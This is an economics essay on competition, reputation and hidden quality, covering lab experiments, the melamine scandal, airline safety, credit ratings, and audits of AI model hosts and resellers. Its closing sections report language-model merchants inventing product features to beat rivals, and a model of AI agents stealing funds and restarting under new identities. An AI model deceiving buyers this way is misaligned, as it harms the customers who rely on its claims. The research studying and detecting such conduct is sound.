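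Quality can fall quickly as the number of sellers grows. Suppose buyers will pay q(1 − Q) for a unit of quality q when total output is Q, and each unit costs q²/2 to make. A monopolist chooses a quality of 0.67 and an output of 0.33. With two sellers, output rises to 0.60 but quality drops to 0.20. Buyers' total gain barely changes, while total welfare falls by about a third. With ten sellers, quality is below 0.01.

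A legal minimum can reverse this. In the same example, a market with very many sellers does better than a monopoly if the law can enforce a quality of at least 0.31, slightly less than half of what the monopolist would choose. Fleckinger therefore regards competition and minimum standards as complements. He thinks the problem is harder for products such as wine, whose quality an inspector cannot easily measure. This difficulty may be one reason European law lets French winegrowers' organizations restrict output much as a cartel would.

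McQuade and colleagues are more optimistic about a second seller. They expect it to raise welfare, because output grows substantially while quality has only begun to fall, though they agree that further competition eventually does harm. In their basic model, buyers will pay something even for the lowest quality, whereas in Fleckinger's model a product without any quality is worthless, so a fall in quality does more damage. A second seller is therefore more likely to help where the worst product still has some value, as with pencils, than where it has none, as with smoke alarms.

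More specific labels are a remedy that doesn't require reducing the number of sellers. McQuade and colleagues show that if labels let buyers divide sellers into smaller groups, for example by region instead of by country, quality, output and profits all rise, and buyers gain too. Each seller then shares a label with fewer others but still competes with the same number.

A minimum standard in one exporting country also benefits buyers everywhere. It raises profits for that country's firms and lowers them for exporters elsewhere, which may explain why producers sometimes ask for regulation. The United States Department of Justice opposed such a standard for Michigan's tart cherries, arguing that growers could use it to restrict supply. In the model, this objection holds if buyers do not care about quality, but if they do, a moderate standard can increase output as well as quality.

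### The Chinese milk scandal

In September 2008, news broke that baby milk powder from the Chinese company Sanlu contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The Cattle Site's *Mirror on Melamine as China's Dairy Exports Drop* (2009) reports official figures of six children dead and 296,000 infants ill. Inspectors then found melamine in other companies' products.

Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used customs records and the official inspection reports to measure how far the damage spread. Export revenue at firms with contaminated products fell by 84 percent relative to the national trend for industry. The effect on other dairy exporters was 64 percent as large, which implies a fall of about 54 percent.

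These figures suggest how much a shared name weakens the incentive to be careful. A firm that expected all its rivals to behave would risk 84 percent of its export revenue by selling contaminated milk. But if it expected some rival to cause a scandal anyway, it would lose about 54 percent even if it stayed honest, so by staying honest it would save only 30 percent of its export revenue. The study measures what happened after the scandal, so it cannot show that this reasoning led anyone to adulterate milk.

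Many governments banned Chinese dairy products, but the estimates are similar for countries that did not. Firms that passed the Chinese government's inspections did no better than uninspected firms. Foreign buyers may have distrusted the inspectors, or may not have known which firms had passed. Bai and colleagues find some support for the second explanation, since the damage to innocent firms was smaller in countries where people had better information about which firms were involved.

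New exporters suffered more than established ones from the damage to the common name, presumably because foreign buyers knew little else about them. For the same reason, a common name can be valuable when its reputation is good. A small farm may sell too little for buyers to learn its name, but they can learn what to expect from its region. *The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that collective branding can encourage investment in quality, and so improve welfare, even when it gives its members market power.

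## What experiments and real markets show

Hidden quality is as hard for researchers to observe as it is for buyers, so economists have tested theories of reputation largely in laboratories, where volunteers play buyers and sellers for money and the experimenter sees every choice. In real markets, economists have to infer bad quality from its consequences, such as accidents.

An early experiment supports Klein and Leffler's account of the premium. Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr reported in 2004 that buyers who could not enforce quality stayed with sellers who had treated them well and paid those sellers generously. When a third party enforced quality, buyers stopped doing this, as the theory predicts, because they no longer needed to give sellers a reason to be honest.

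### Letting buyers choose their seller

Experimenters often study reputation with a trust game, in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller and the seller then decides whether to honor that trust. In *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012), anonymous sellers behaved badly and buyers did not trust them. Efficiency quadrupled when buyers could recognize individual sellers, but still reached only a third of the maximum. Giving buyers every seller's complete record had no further effect. Competition among sellers, combined with a little information, almost entirely eliminated the bad behavior and distrust.

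In *Pricing and Trust* (2007), Huck, Ruchala and Tyran studied what happens when sellers also set prices. (The final version appeared in 2016 as *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*.) They divided 288 people, mostly students, into markets of four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 30 rounds. A high-quality unit was worth 85 points to the buyer and cost the seller 30, while a low-quality unit was worth 60 and cost 5. A buyer could avoid the risk of low quality by taking a simple item, which earned the buyer 20 points and the seller 15. A seller with no visitors earned nothing.

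In half of the markets, the computer sent each buyer to a random seller every round. Huck and colleagues call these markets monopolies because the buyer could not go elsewhere, though he might meet all four sellers during the game. In the other half, buyers chose their seller. Some sellers could set any price from 40 to 85, while others had to charge 55. Everyone could see what quality each seller delivered in every earlier round.

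| How buyers met sellers | Average posted price | Buyers who risked the uncertain good | High quality among units sold | Points per buyer | Points per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, free prices | 59.60 | 36% | 60% | 612 | 653 |
| Assigned, fixed price | 55 | 51% | 73% | 649 | 709 |
| Chosen, free prices | 47.06 | 85% | 80% | 1,058 | 504 |
| Chosen, fixed price | 55 | 90% | 94% | 831 | 758 |

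The two fixed-price rows isolate the effect of letting buyers choose their seller. With that choice, many more buyers risked buying the uncertain good, and they received low quality in 6 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent without it.

One reason is that choice reduced what a seller could earn after losing buyers' trust. At a price of 55, an honest sale earned 25 points and cheating saved the seller another 25. When buyers could not leave, a distrusted seller still earned 15 points on each simple item, and so lost only 10 points per round. Cheating was therefore profitable unless the distrust lasted at least three rounds. When buyers could leave, a distrusted seller earned nothing, so losing a single round of sales cancelled the gain. Bar-Isaac's model describes this benefit of adding a first rival.

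Sellers in Huck and colleagues' experiment kept quality high until the last round or two, when it collapsed. By the logic of the chainstore paradox, they should never have delivered high quality, because the game had a fixed end. The theory seems to overestimate how far ahead people reason, but the late collapse suggests that sellers are honest for the sake of later sales, as the theory assumes.

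Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, suspect that gratitude also played a part, because sellers in these games always earn something when a buyer trusts them. They point to a version of the 2012 experiment in which sellers received a basic amount whether or not anyone chose them. Sellers with many customers delivered low quality more often than sellers with few in that version, but were more honest in the ordinary versions. This objection weakens the case for reputation somewhat, but gratitude alone would not explain why sellers stopped being honest at the end of the game.

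### When sellers can cut their prices

When buyers could choose and sellers could set prices, sellers competed hard on price. Average posted prices fell from about 58 to 45 in the first 12 rounds, and in the second half of the game buyers paid 40.76 on average, just above the minimum. Low quality made up 20 percent of sales, compared with 6 percent when the price was fixed.

Buyers chose the cheapest seller in 85 percent of their purchases and the seller with the best record in only 58 percent. Honest sellers could not charge extra for their reputation. Their average price was 42.42, slightly less than the 44.35 charged by sellers who delivered low quality. Huck and colleagues conclude that buyers gave reputation too little attention when they could also compare prices, and that a fixed price made them look at sellers' records again.

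The buyers may have been more sensible than this suggests. High quality was worth 25 points more to them than low quality, so paying 4 points more made sense only if it raised the chance of high quality by at least 16 percentage points. And in 65 percent of the cases in which they bought from the cheapest seller, that seller also had the best record, so they did not have to choose between a low price and a good record.

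Buyers did much better under price competition, earning an average of 1,058 points, compared with 831 at the fixed price. They paid about 12 points less per unit and lost an average of only 3.5 points per purchase to the additional low-quality units. Sellers earned a third less than at the fixed price.

The extra cheating also didn't waste much. In this game, high quality costs 25 points more to make and is worth exactly 25 points more to the buyer, so a seller who delivers low quality gains what the buyer loses. A buyer and a seller together earned 1,562 points with free prices and 1,589 with fixed ones, a difference of less than 2 percent. When Huck and colleagues say that price competition lowers efficiency, they mean that fewer meetings ended in a high-quality sale. In the running example, high quality is worth 6 more but costs only 2 more, so the same increase in cheating would destroy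 0.56 of value per unit sold.

The evidence about prices is also weaker than the evidence about choice. Each treatment had nine separate markets. When buyers were free to choose, the effect of fixed prices on quality was significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.031), but the increase in trade could easily have been due to chance. Choice had much larger and clearer effects on both.

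The experiment sets a minimum price, so it does not reproduce the collapse that Kranton's theory allows. An honest seller always earned at least 10 points on a sale, so competition could shrink the premium but not remove it. Even at a price of 40, three more rounds of sales were worth more than the 25 points a seller could save by cheating. For most of the game, sellers therefore had enough future profit at stake to keep them honest, provided buyers left those who cheated. Some cheated anyway, which supports Huck and colleagues' view that buyers were not punishing them reliably.

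With captive buyers, the fixed price of 55 increased both trade and quality, even though it was lower than the prices sellers chose for themselves. Sellers who expect more customers have more to lose by cheating. But according to a 2015 version of the paper, when the fixed price is too low, buyers are less attentive to quality and quality falls.

### Experts who can cheat in two ways

Mimra and colleagues asked whether price competition does more damage when buyers know less. Their markets had four experts and four customers and lasted 16 rounds. Each round, every customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and cured only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both kinds. A cure was worth 10 to the customer.

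An expert could cheat by undertreating, which meant giving the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem, or by overcharging, which meant giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Customers noticed undertreatment because the problem remained. They never learned whether they had been overcharged, because cured customers could not tell which treatment they had received. The experiment therefore combines an experience good with a credence good.

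In half the markets, experts set their own prices. In the others, the experimenters fixed prices for the first nine rounds at 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so that an honest expert earned 2 either way. Customers saw either their own past dealings with each expert or everyone's. There were eight markets in each experimental condition, with 64 participants. The table covers the first nine rounds, when experts still had a reputation to protect.

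| Prices | Records customers saw | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Their own | 31% | 71% | 70% |
| Fixed | Everyone's | 24% | 41% | 84% |
| Free | Their own | 58% | 78% | 59% |
| Free | Everyone's | 63% | 87% | 63% |

Undertreatment was about twice as common when experts could set their own prices. Customers still went to an expert in more than 85 percent of rounds in both free-price treatments. With fixed prices, they did so in 73 percent of rounds when they saw only their own records and in 96 percent when they saw everyone's.

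Experts who had cheated cut their prices to win customers back. The average price they posted for the expensive treatment was 7.30 before they first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards, which barely covered its cost. When experts could set their own prices, customers went back more often to those who had undertreated them than when prices were fixed. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat loses its customers permanently, but here a cheat could keep some of them by charging less, so it lost less by cheating.

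In Kranton's model, the seller who undercuts has an honest record, but in the laboratory the discount often came from a seller who had already cheated, and customers accepted it. Both kinds of discounting reduce the reward for honesty, but customers could stop the second by refusing to buy from sellers who have cheated.

Low prices alone do not seem to explain the result. Mimra and colleagues ran eight more markets with fixed prices of 3 and 7, which halved an honest expert's profit to 1 per customer. Undertreatment was 28 percent when customers saw their own records and 33 percent when they saw everyone's, still far below the rates with free prices. But free prices fell even lower over time, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of freedom to cut prices from the effect of low prices.

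Fixing prices below cost gives no protection against undertreatment. In the last seven rounds, the experimenters fixed the price of the expensive treatment at 3, half its cost. Undertreatment in those markets rose to 87 percent, compared with 78 percent in markets with free prices. All participants knew from the start that the price would fall, and experts began to cheat in the ninth round, just before it did.

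With free prices, reputation hardly reduced undertreatment. In a 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, which had the same design as Mimra and colleagues' experiment, the undertreatment rate was 61 percent when customers could not tell experts apart and 59 percent when they could. In Huck and colleagues' markets, by contrast, sellers with free prices delivered high quality 80 percent of the time. The minimum price in those markets may account for much of the difference, since it guaranteed honest sellers a profit, whereas Mimra and colleagues' experts could post prices below cost. A reputation was also worth little to an expert with few customers. At the fixed prices of 4 and 8, an honest expert with one customer earned 2 a round, compared with 1.6 for an expert with none.

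Overcharging remained common even when undertreatment was rare. Customers who saw only their own records had no good way to detect it, and experts with fixed prices overcharged them in 71 percent of cases. The rate dropped to 41 percent when customers could see what everyone had paid. Half of all problems were minor, so an expert who charged everyone for the expensive treatment was probably cheating, even though no single customer could prove it. Pooled records can therefore turn part of a credence good into an experience good. But the improvement was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when the fixed prices were 3 and 7, presumably because charging honestly had become too unprofitable.

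When prices were not fixed, overcharging was higher if customers could see everyone's records, and undertreatment was no lower. Mimra and colleagues suggest that the extra information made customers compare prices more closely, which pushed prices down further and gave experts less reason to be honest. A review site that shows prices and ratings side by side may therefore improve quality less than one would hope.

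Letting sellers set their own prices can also help. Mimra and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which experts could not build reputations. The market was more efficient when experts set their own prices, because honest experts used prices to show that they could be trusted. Fixed prices have an advantage only if customers can tell sellers apart and reward the good ones.

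The laboratory results are better evidence of the direction in which a change in the rules moves behaviour than of how often real experts cheat. Mimra and colleagues mention tests by the German automobile club ADAC in which about 5 percent of garages charged for repairs they had not done. Real mechanics risk prosecution, have colleagues who may talk, and may dislike cheating a person they have met.

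Repeat business may also matter less outside the laboratory. In a field experiment that Mimra and colleagues describe, Henry Schneider took a car with defects he had arranged to garages. He gave some a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and he told others he was about to move away. Garages often did too much or too little work in both cases, and he found no evidence that the prospect of his return made them more honest. Perhaps mechanics did not believe him, or expected that even a regular customer would never find out.

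### Airline profits and accidents

Airline safety is a harder test for reputation, because neglect seldom causes an accident. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether 35 large American passenger airlines had more accidents in the year after a less profitable one, using data from 1957 to 1986. She used the previous year's profit because an accident itself costs an airline money and so can lower profit in the same year.

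Rose counted all accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, because fatal accidents alone were too rare. The average airline had one about every six years. She adjusted for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska and changes over time that affected every airline. As a second measure, she used less serious incidents reported between 1981 and 1986. These were about 30 times as common as accidents, but a careful airline might report more of them than a careless one.

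Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small or medium-sized. This fits the idea that sellers have a reason to be careful only if they expect future profits, but other explanations fit equally well. An airline that is short of cash may be unable to pay for maintenance, and one close to bankruptcy may take risks because its creditors would bear much of the loss. Bad management could also reduce both profit and safety.

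The effect may be stronger among smaller airlines because their neglect is less likely to be detected. The airlines Rose studied had about three accidents per million departures in the 1980s. If neglect raised that rate by half, an airline with 300,000 departures a year would have a 36 percent chance of at least one extra accident each year, while an airline with 20,000 would have a 3 percent chance. With the costs and discount factor of the running example, the larger airline would need a premium of 0.61 to stay careful. The smaller one would need 7.4, far more than customers would pay. But small airlines are also more likely to run short of cash, so we can't tell from size alone which explanation is right.

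Rose measured the effect of profit on safety, not the effect of the number of rivals, so her results do not show that competition makes flying more dangerous. She says they are not an argument for or against the deregulation of American airlines, which began in 1978. Judging deregulation from her results would require knowing how much it reduced profits and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before it.

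More direct evidence on deregulation is reassuring. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports another of Rose's calculations. She estimated the downward trend in accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. Actual rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to the trend or slightly below it. Government safety inspections continued throughout, so the comparison shows that price competition need not reduce safety when a regulator enforces minimum standards, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened without inspections and standards.

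A later study found a more complicated link between profit and safety. According to a Brigham Young University news release, Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. A 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Managers just short of a target may be tempted to save a little on safety to reach it, whereas those far from it have no such reason. If so, safety depends less on the total profit an airline could lose than the theory assumes, and more on whether small savings would help it reach a target.

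### Customers who want a favourable verdict

In all the markets discussed so far, customers would prefer high quality if they could be sure of getting it. But a driver who takes his car for an emissions test usually just wants it to pass. If the garage passes a car that should have failed, the driver avoids paying for a repair and other people breathe the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined how competition affects such tests, using 28 million results from more than 11,000 garages and other testing facilities. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

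The second result helps to explain the first. Customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when there were more garages to choose from. They seem to have looked for a more lenient garage when one was close by, which gave garages a reason to be lenient. Cars might be cleaner in neighbourhoods with more garages, but that would not explain the second result. The study found an association, and its data do not directly show whether any particular car should have failed.

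Customers can leave a seller who disappoints them, as they could in Huck and colleagues' experiment, where this kept sellers honest. The threat of losing customers leads sellers to provide what customers want, whether that is sound brakes or a pass certificate. Reputation may even work better for leniency than for quality, because a driver learns at once whether his car has passed.

Fixed prices improved quality in the laboratory because sellers could attract customers only by being honest, but they can also reduce it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* argues that competition is especially likely to encourage violations when garages cannot compete freely on price, since they can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

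A reputation premium does not help here. Suppose a garage earns a profit of m on each test and has N regular customers, each of whom comes once per period. If it fails a customer, he leaves with probability x. If it passes him illegally, an inspector catches it with probability d and closes it down. A customer's future business is worth V = δm/(1 − δ). By being lenient, the garage protects future business worth xV and risks losing dNV, so leniency pays if

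x > dN.

The profit m cancels out because a higher price raises the value of the licence and the value of keeping each customer by the same proportion. More rivals make leniency more attractive because customers leave more readily and each garage has fewer of them to lose. If a garage has 500 customers and one in ten leaves after a failed test, inspectors need to catch only one illegal pass in 5,000. If new rivals halve its customers and double the share who leave, inspectors need to catch one in 1,250. These rates are low because the assumed punishment is closure. If the punishment is a small fine, inspectors have to catch far more.

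Publishing each garage's record helps customers find honest mechanics, but publishing pass rates would help drivers find lenient testers. If a single public body did all the testing, drivers couldn't shop around, but there would also be no pressure to keep queues short. Alternatively, someone other than the driver could choose the tester.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies serve both kinds of customer. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The company wants a high rating, while the investors who lend to it want an accurate one. An agency that flatters every borrower will eventually lose investors' trust, and borrowers will then have no reason to pay for its ratings. The agency therefore has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, but borrowers can take their business to a more generous rival.

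Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business, but Fitch later grew large enough to compete with them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that as competition from Fitch increased, the two older agencies issued higher ratings. Those ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

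The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence than the higher ratings. Ratings might have risen because borrowers became safer, but that would not by itself make ratings less informative. But Fitch did not gain business at random. It may have grown fastest where borrowers were becoming harder to judge for other reasons, which would produce a similar pattern.

Two explanations are plausible. A third agency may have given borrowers more opportunity to shop for a good rating, as drivers do with emissions tests. Or it may have reduced the older agencies' future profits, so that a reputation with investors was worth less, as in Klein and Leffler's theory. Having investors choose and pay the agency would help if the problem was borrowers' shopping, even with three agencies, but might not if the agencies' profits had become too small. A similar conflict of interest can arise when AI developers pay their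 own auditors.

### Testing the upside-down U

Laboratory evidence supports the prediction that a first rival improves quality when customers want it. Even when sellers set their own prices, buyers who could choose among four sellers got high quality in 80 percent of purchases, compared with 60 percent for buyers who could not choose. Competition does better here than in the running example, where a single seller and many competing sellers need the same patience to stay honest.

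None of these studies tests Dana and Fong's upside-down U directly. A test would have to compare a single seller, a small group and a large group, with customers who want quality and sellers who are free to set prices. The experiments always had four sellers and varied only the buyers' freedom to choose among them. Rose did not measure the number of rivals. Bennett and colleagues did, but their customers wanted leniency. Becker and Milbourn studied a market that went from two agencies to three, and the decline in accuracy resembles the falling side of the curve. But the paying customers in that market gain from inaccuracy, so competition could have reduced accuracy without breaking up any collusion.

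The experiments also did not produce the tacit collusion on which Dana and Fong's result depends. The four sellers in Huck and colleagues' experiment could see one another's prices and met for 30 rounds, yet they cut prices almost to the minimum. With only two sellers, prices might have stayed higher. The fixed end of the game also made collusion harder, because sellers near the end have no price war to fear.

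A fairer laboratory test would run the same market with one, two, four and ten sellers and no minimum price. After each round, a random draw would decide whether the game continued, and the chance of continuing would act as the discount factor. If Dana and Fong are right, two sellers should be able to sustain high quality at some discount factors where one seller and ten cannot, and those pairs should charge high prices. If two sellers deliver high quality at low prices, something other than collusion must be sustaining quality.

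## Hosted AI models as a test of price competition

Hosted AI models are closer to the running example than airlines or garages are. When a developer such as Meta releases a model openly, it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and many companies, known as hosts, sell access to the same model at a posted price per token (a word or part of one). Customers can often switch hosts just by changing a web address in their program.

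A host can cut its costs by compressing the model, which means storing the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory, or by running a smaller model under the same name. The customer sees only the answers. Even the genuine model's answers to the same question vary, so one poor answer is weak evidence that the host has changed the model, and a customer may never learn that the advertised model would have done better.

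Buyers have an advantage that diners and car owners lack, because the genuine weights are public and anyone who can run them can compare a host's answers with the genuine model's.

### Comparing a host with the genuine model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

1. The tester picks about 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers to each from the host and ten from the genuine weights.
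2. The tester compares the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
3. If the host runs the genuine model, its answers should resemble the genuine ones as closely as answers from a single source resemble each other. If they are less alike, the host may be running something else.
4. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester shuffles the two sets of answers together, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split produces a gap as large.

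In trials on models that Gao and colleagues had altered themselves, the test typically detected the change 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024 they ran it on 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one host. Eleven (35 percent) deviated from the weights that Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

| Host | Llama models tested | Models that deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
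| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Liang co-founded Together, one of the hosts that passed, though the researchers did not share their results with any host before publishing them.

### Cheating, compression and mistakes

A deviation does not prove that a host cheated. Gao and colleagues list several possible causes, including compression, further training, wrongly applied settings and watermarks (hidden patterns that make a text traceable to the model). Only two hosts had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of them, Together, mentioned compression and still passed every test, so passing may not rule out compression.

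The size of a deviation is little evidence of its cause. One of Perplexity's models differed from the genuine one about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did, but the printed samples look merely repetitive. Perplexity's version named the same publisher in three continuations of a passage about a book, and began two of them with exactly the same words, while the genuine model varied more. A setting that makes a model stick to its most likely words would have this effect without lowering the host's costs. Better evidence of cheating would be a substitute model that costs less to run but is sold at the full price.

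Some compression is also very hard to detect from text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained software to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The same method can tell different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking a model what it is does not help either, because its answer reveals its family name at best, not whether someone has compressed it.

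Compression that is hard to detect may also do little harm. A compressed version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 77.8 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78.2 percent for the original. But compressing a version with 8 billion weights lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 20 to 15 percent. Customers who need a model for difficult work pay for ability it has lost, though those who use it for easy tasks may lose nothing.

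Honest hosts can also fail a test. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness in two models and sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because hosts use different software and the chips' arithmetic varies slightly. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is more sensitive than comparing text, but honest hosts can fail that test too, and many hosts do not reveal the probabilities.

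Secure hardware could avoid these difficulties. Some recent chips can certify which program and weights they are running, so the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Certification reduced a chip's text output by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 requests at once. In the running example, 3 percent of the cost of a high-quality unit is 0.12, about half the reputation premium of 0.22. Certification could therefore be cheaper for customers than paying hosts enough to stay honest, but it works only if hosts agree to adopt it.

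### How well the theory fits

Hosting has many sellers, nearly identical products and customers who can leave immediately. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the genuine model, the theory predicts low quality.

If a host compresses everything it sells, poor detection need not be the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues' test is so cheap that one careful customer could protect all the others by running it in every period and publishing the results. Ignoring false alarms, a detection probability of 77 percent would then raise the premium in the running example only from 0.22 to 0.29.

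This stops working if the host uses the substitute for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into genuine ones, the test did no better than chance once a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model. A host in the running example that cheated on a fifth of its sales would save 0.40 per unit on average, with no extra risk of failing the test. If buyers relied on this test alone, no premium would deter such cheating. Testing more samples would help but cost more.

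A large company that cheats also risks the reputation of its other products. This might explain why Microsoft's Azure passed every test, but Amazon also sells many other products and failed on three of four models. Perhaps Amazon's deviations were engineering choices that it did not regard as cheating, or perhaps its other customers would never have heard of them.

The audit shows that hosts' products differed, but it does not show that price competition was the reason. Gao and colleagues did not measure profit margins or compare models with many hosts to models with few. Such a comparison would be a good test of the theory, because the same company often hosts several models and faces a different number of rivals for each.

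### Resellers without a name to protect

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers that offer access to models, mostly closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell. The resellers claim to pass each request on to the real model. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them between September and December 2025.

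Researchers sent each service a set of questions designed to reveal which model was answering, and compared the answers with a database of known models. The method was right 96 percent of the time on models whose identity they knew. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (46 percent) appeared to be running a model other than the one advertised.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints | Likely to save money? |
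|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A small open model | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | A small open model | 1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A small open model | 1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the lengthy reasoning | 2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version | 1 | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | Unlikely |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini | The larger GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 2 | No |

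About half of these cases look like the substitution that the theory predicts. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of a model with 9 billion weights. A seller has no financial reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered, so the last two cases are more likely to be misdirected requests or errors in the matching. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what any seller intended.

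The right model can also perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly when Google served it, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers, even though its answers matched the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back its reasoning to save money. The nearly identical scores could also have come from a shared fault, since 11 of the 17 services run on the same open-source reselling software or a closely related program.

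Among the 24 endpoints, there was no clear relationship between the loss of accuracy and the price charged relative to the official price, though 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few to show that price never matters. Klein and Leffler's price premium assures quality only if sellers who cheat lose it, and these sellers may have had little to lose, since anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

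Buyers and sellers have begun to respond to the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that several sellers outside their sample now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and that websites offering automatic checks have appeared. Four of the 17 services have closed, but the study does not establish why. None of this shows that sellers became more honest. A badge that a seller awards itself is no more believable than any other claim of high quality. Repeating the audit on the same endpoints after publishing the results would show whether exposure changes how sellers behave.

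Cheaper tests would make such repeats easier. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) develops a cheaper test of resellers and evaluates it on 16 models. It also tries to estimate what share of requests a seller diverts to another model, which addresses the partial cheating that defeated the earlier test.

### Agents that can abandon their names

A reseller may take a while to rebuild a business under another name, but AI agents, programs that carry out paid tasks on their own, may be able to do it in seconds. Some agents use public registries where anyone can create an identity and collect ratings without revealing who controls it.

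*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money. The amount of business it attracts depends on its average rating and the length of the record behind that rating. In each period it can work honestly for a fee, or take some of the money it holds and start again with almost no reputation. The results come from theory and computer calculations, not data from real agents.

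In this model, a better reputation increases both what the agent would lose by stealing and what it could steal. Suppose reputations change very slowly. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns a fee of 0.06 per period on each unit of business and could steal 0.70 of that unit. With δ at 0.9, the fees are worth 0.06/0.1 = 0.60, which is less than the agent could steal, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. With δ at 0.95, they are worth 1.20, so a better reputation makes the agent more honest. Comparing the value of the fees with the amount the agent could steal is essentially Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty.

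Here, however, the agent can return at a cost of 0.05. With δ at 0.9, Gatta and colleagues' formula implies that an agent with less than about 45 percent of the maximum business stays honest, because it could not steal enough to make starting again worthwhile, while a busier agent steals. Customers who give more business to an agent with a good record may therefore tempt it to steal.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals can remove that temptation. In this example, if tying up the deposit costs 3 percent of its value per period, a deposit equal to a tenth of the business handled would keep agents of every size honest. But deposits also make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues find that an honest agent with a larger deposit puts no more effort into quality, and may put in less.

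They also find that agents are generally more honest when a theft forces them to start again under a new identity than when they can keep their old one, which seems to contradict the usual worry about new names. This is because their calculations treat a theft as just one very bad rating, so an agent that keeps its name also keeps most of its reputation. If customers refused to deal with a known thief at all, keeping the old name would be the harsher punishment.

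### Penalties for AI merchants

Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent calculates what is most profitable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when they run shops. Its simulated marketplace used products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each AI merchant saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing to attract buyers.

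When their instructions stressed beating rivals, the merchants invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added, even though they had also been told to be honest. They rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but did so much more often when several merchants sold the same thing. This fits the idea that competition between similar sellers encourages cheating, although the instructions to win must have contributed.

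Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty for a platform that sees complaints but cannot check the claims. The penalty starts when a merchant's complaint rate exceeds a threshold set slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints against honest merchants. Each complaint above the threshold lowers the merchant's rating, which reduces its sales. The penalty is up to 4.6 times as severe for a highly rated merchant, because the researchers assumed that buyers scrutinize trusted merchants less and so complain less often when misled. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a simpler penalty that counted every complaint.

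The penalty protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest merchants, but on its own it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when a fall in their rating also triggered a note prompting them to reconsider their recent changes. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. An unrelated note sent at the same moments had no effect.

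Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants were honest out of self-interest. But they also report that showing the note in every round made merchants honest even when lying cost them nothing, which suggests that the wording mattered more than any calculation of profit. A penalty may work better on the owners of such merchants, who can compare profits and rewrite the instructions. An owner who profits from false claims, though, has no reason to add the note unless the penalty is large enough to make honesty more profitable.

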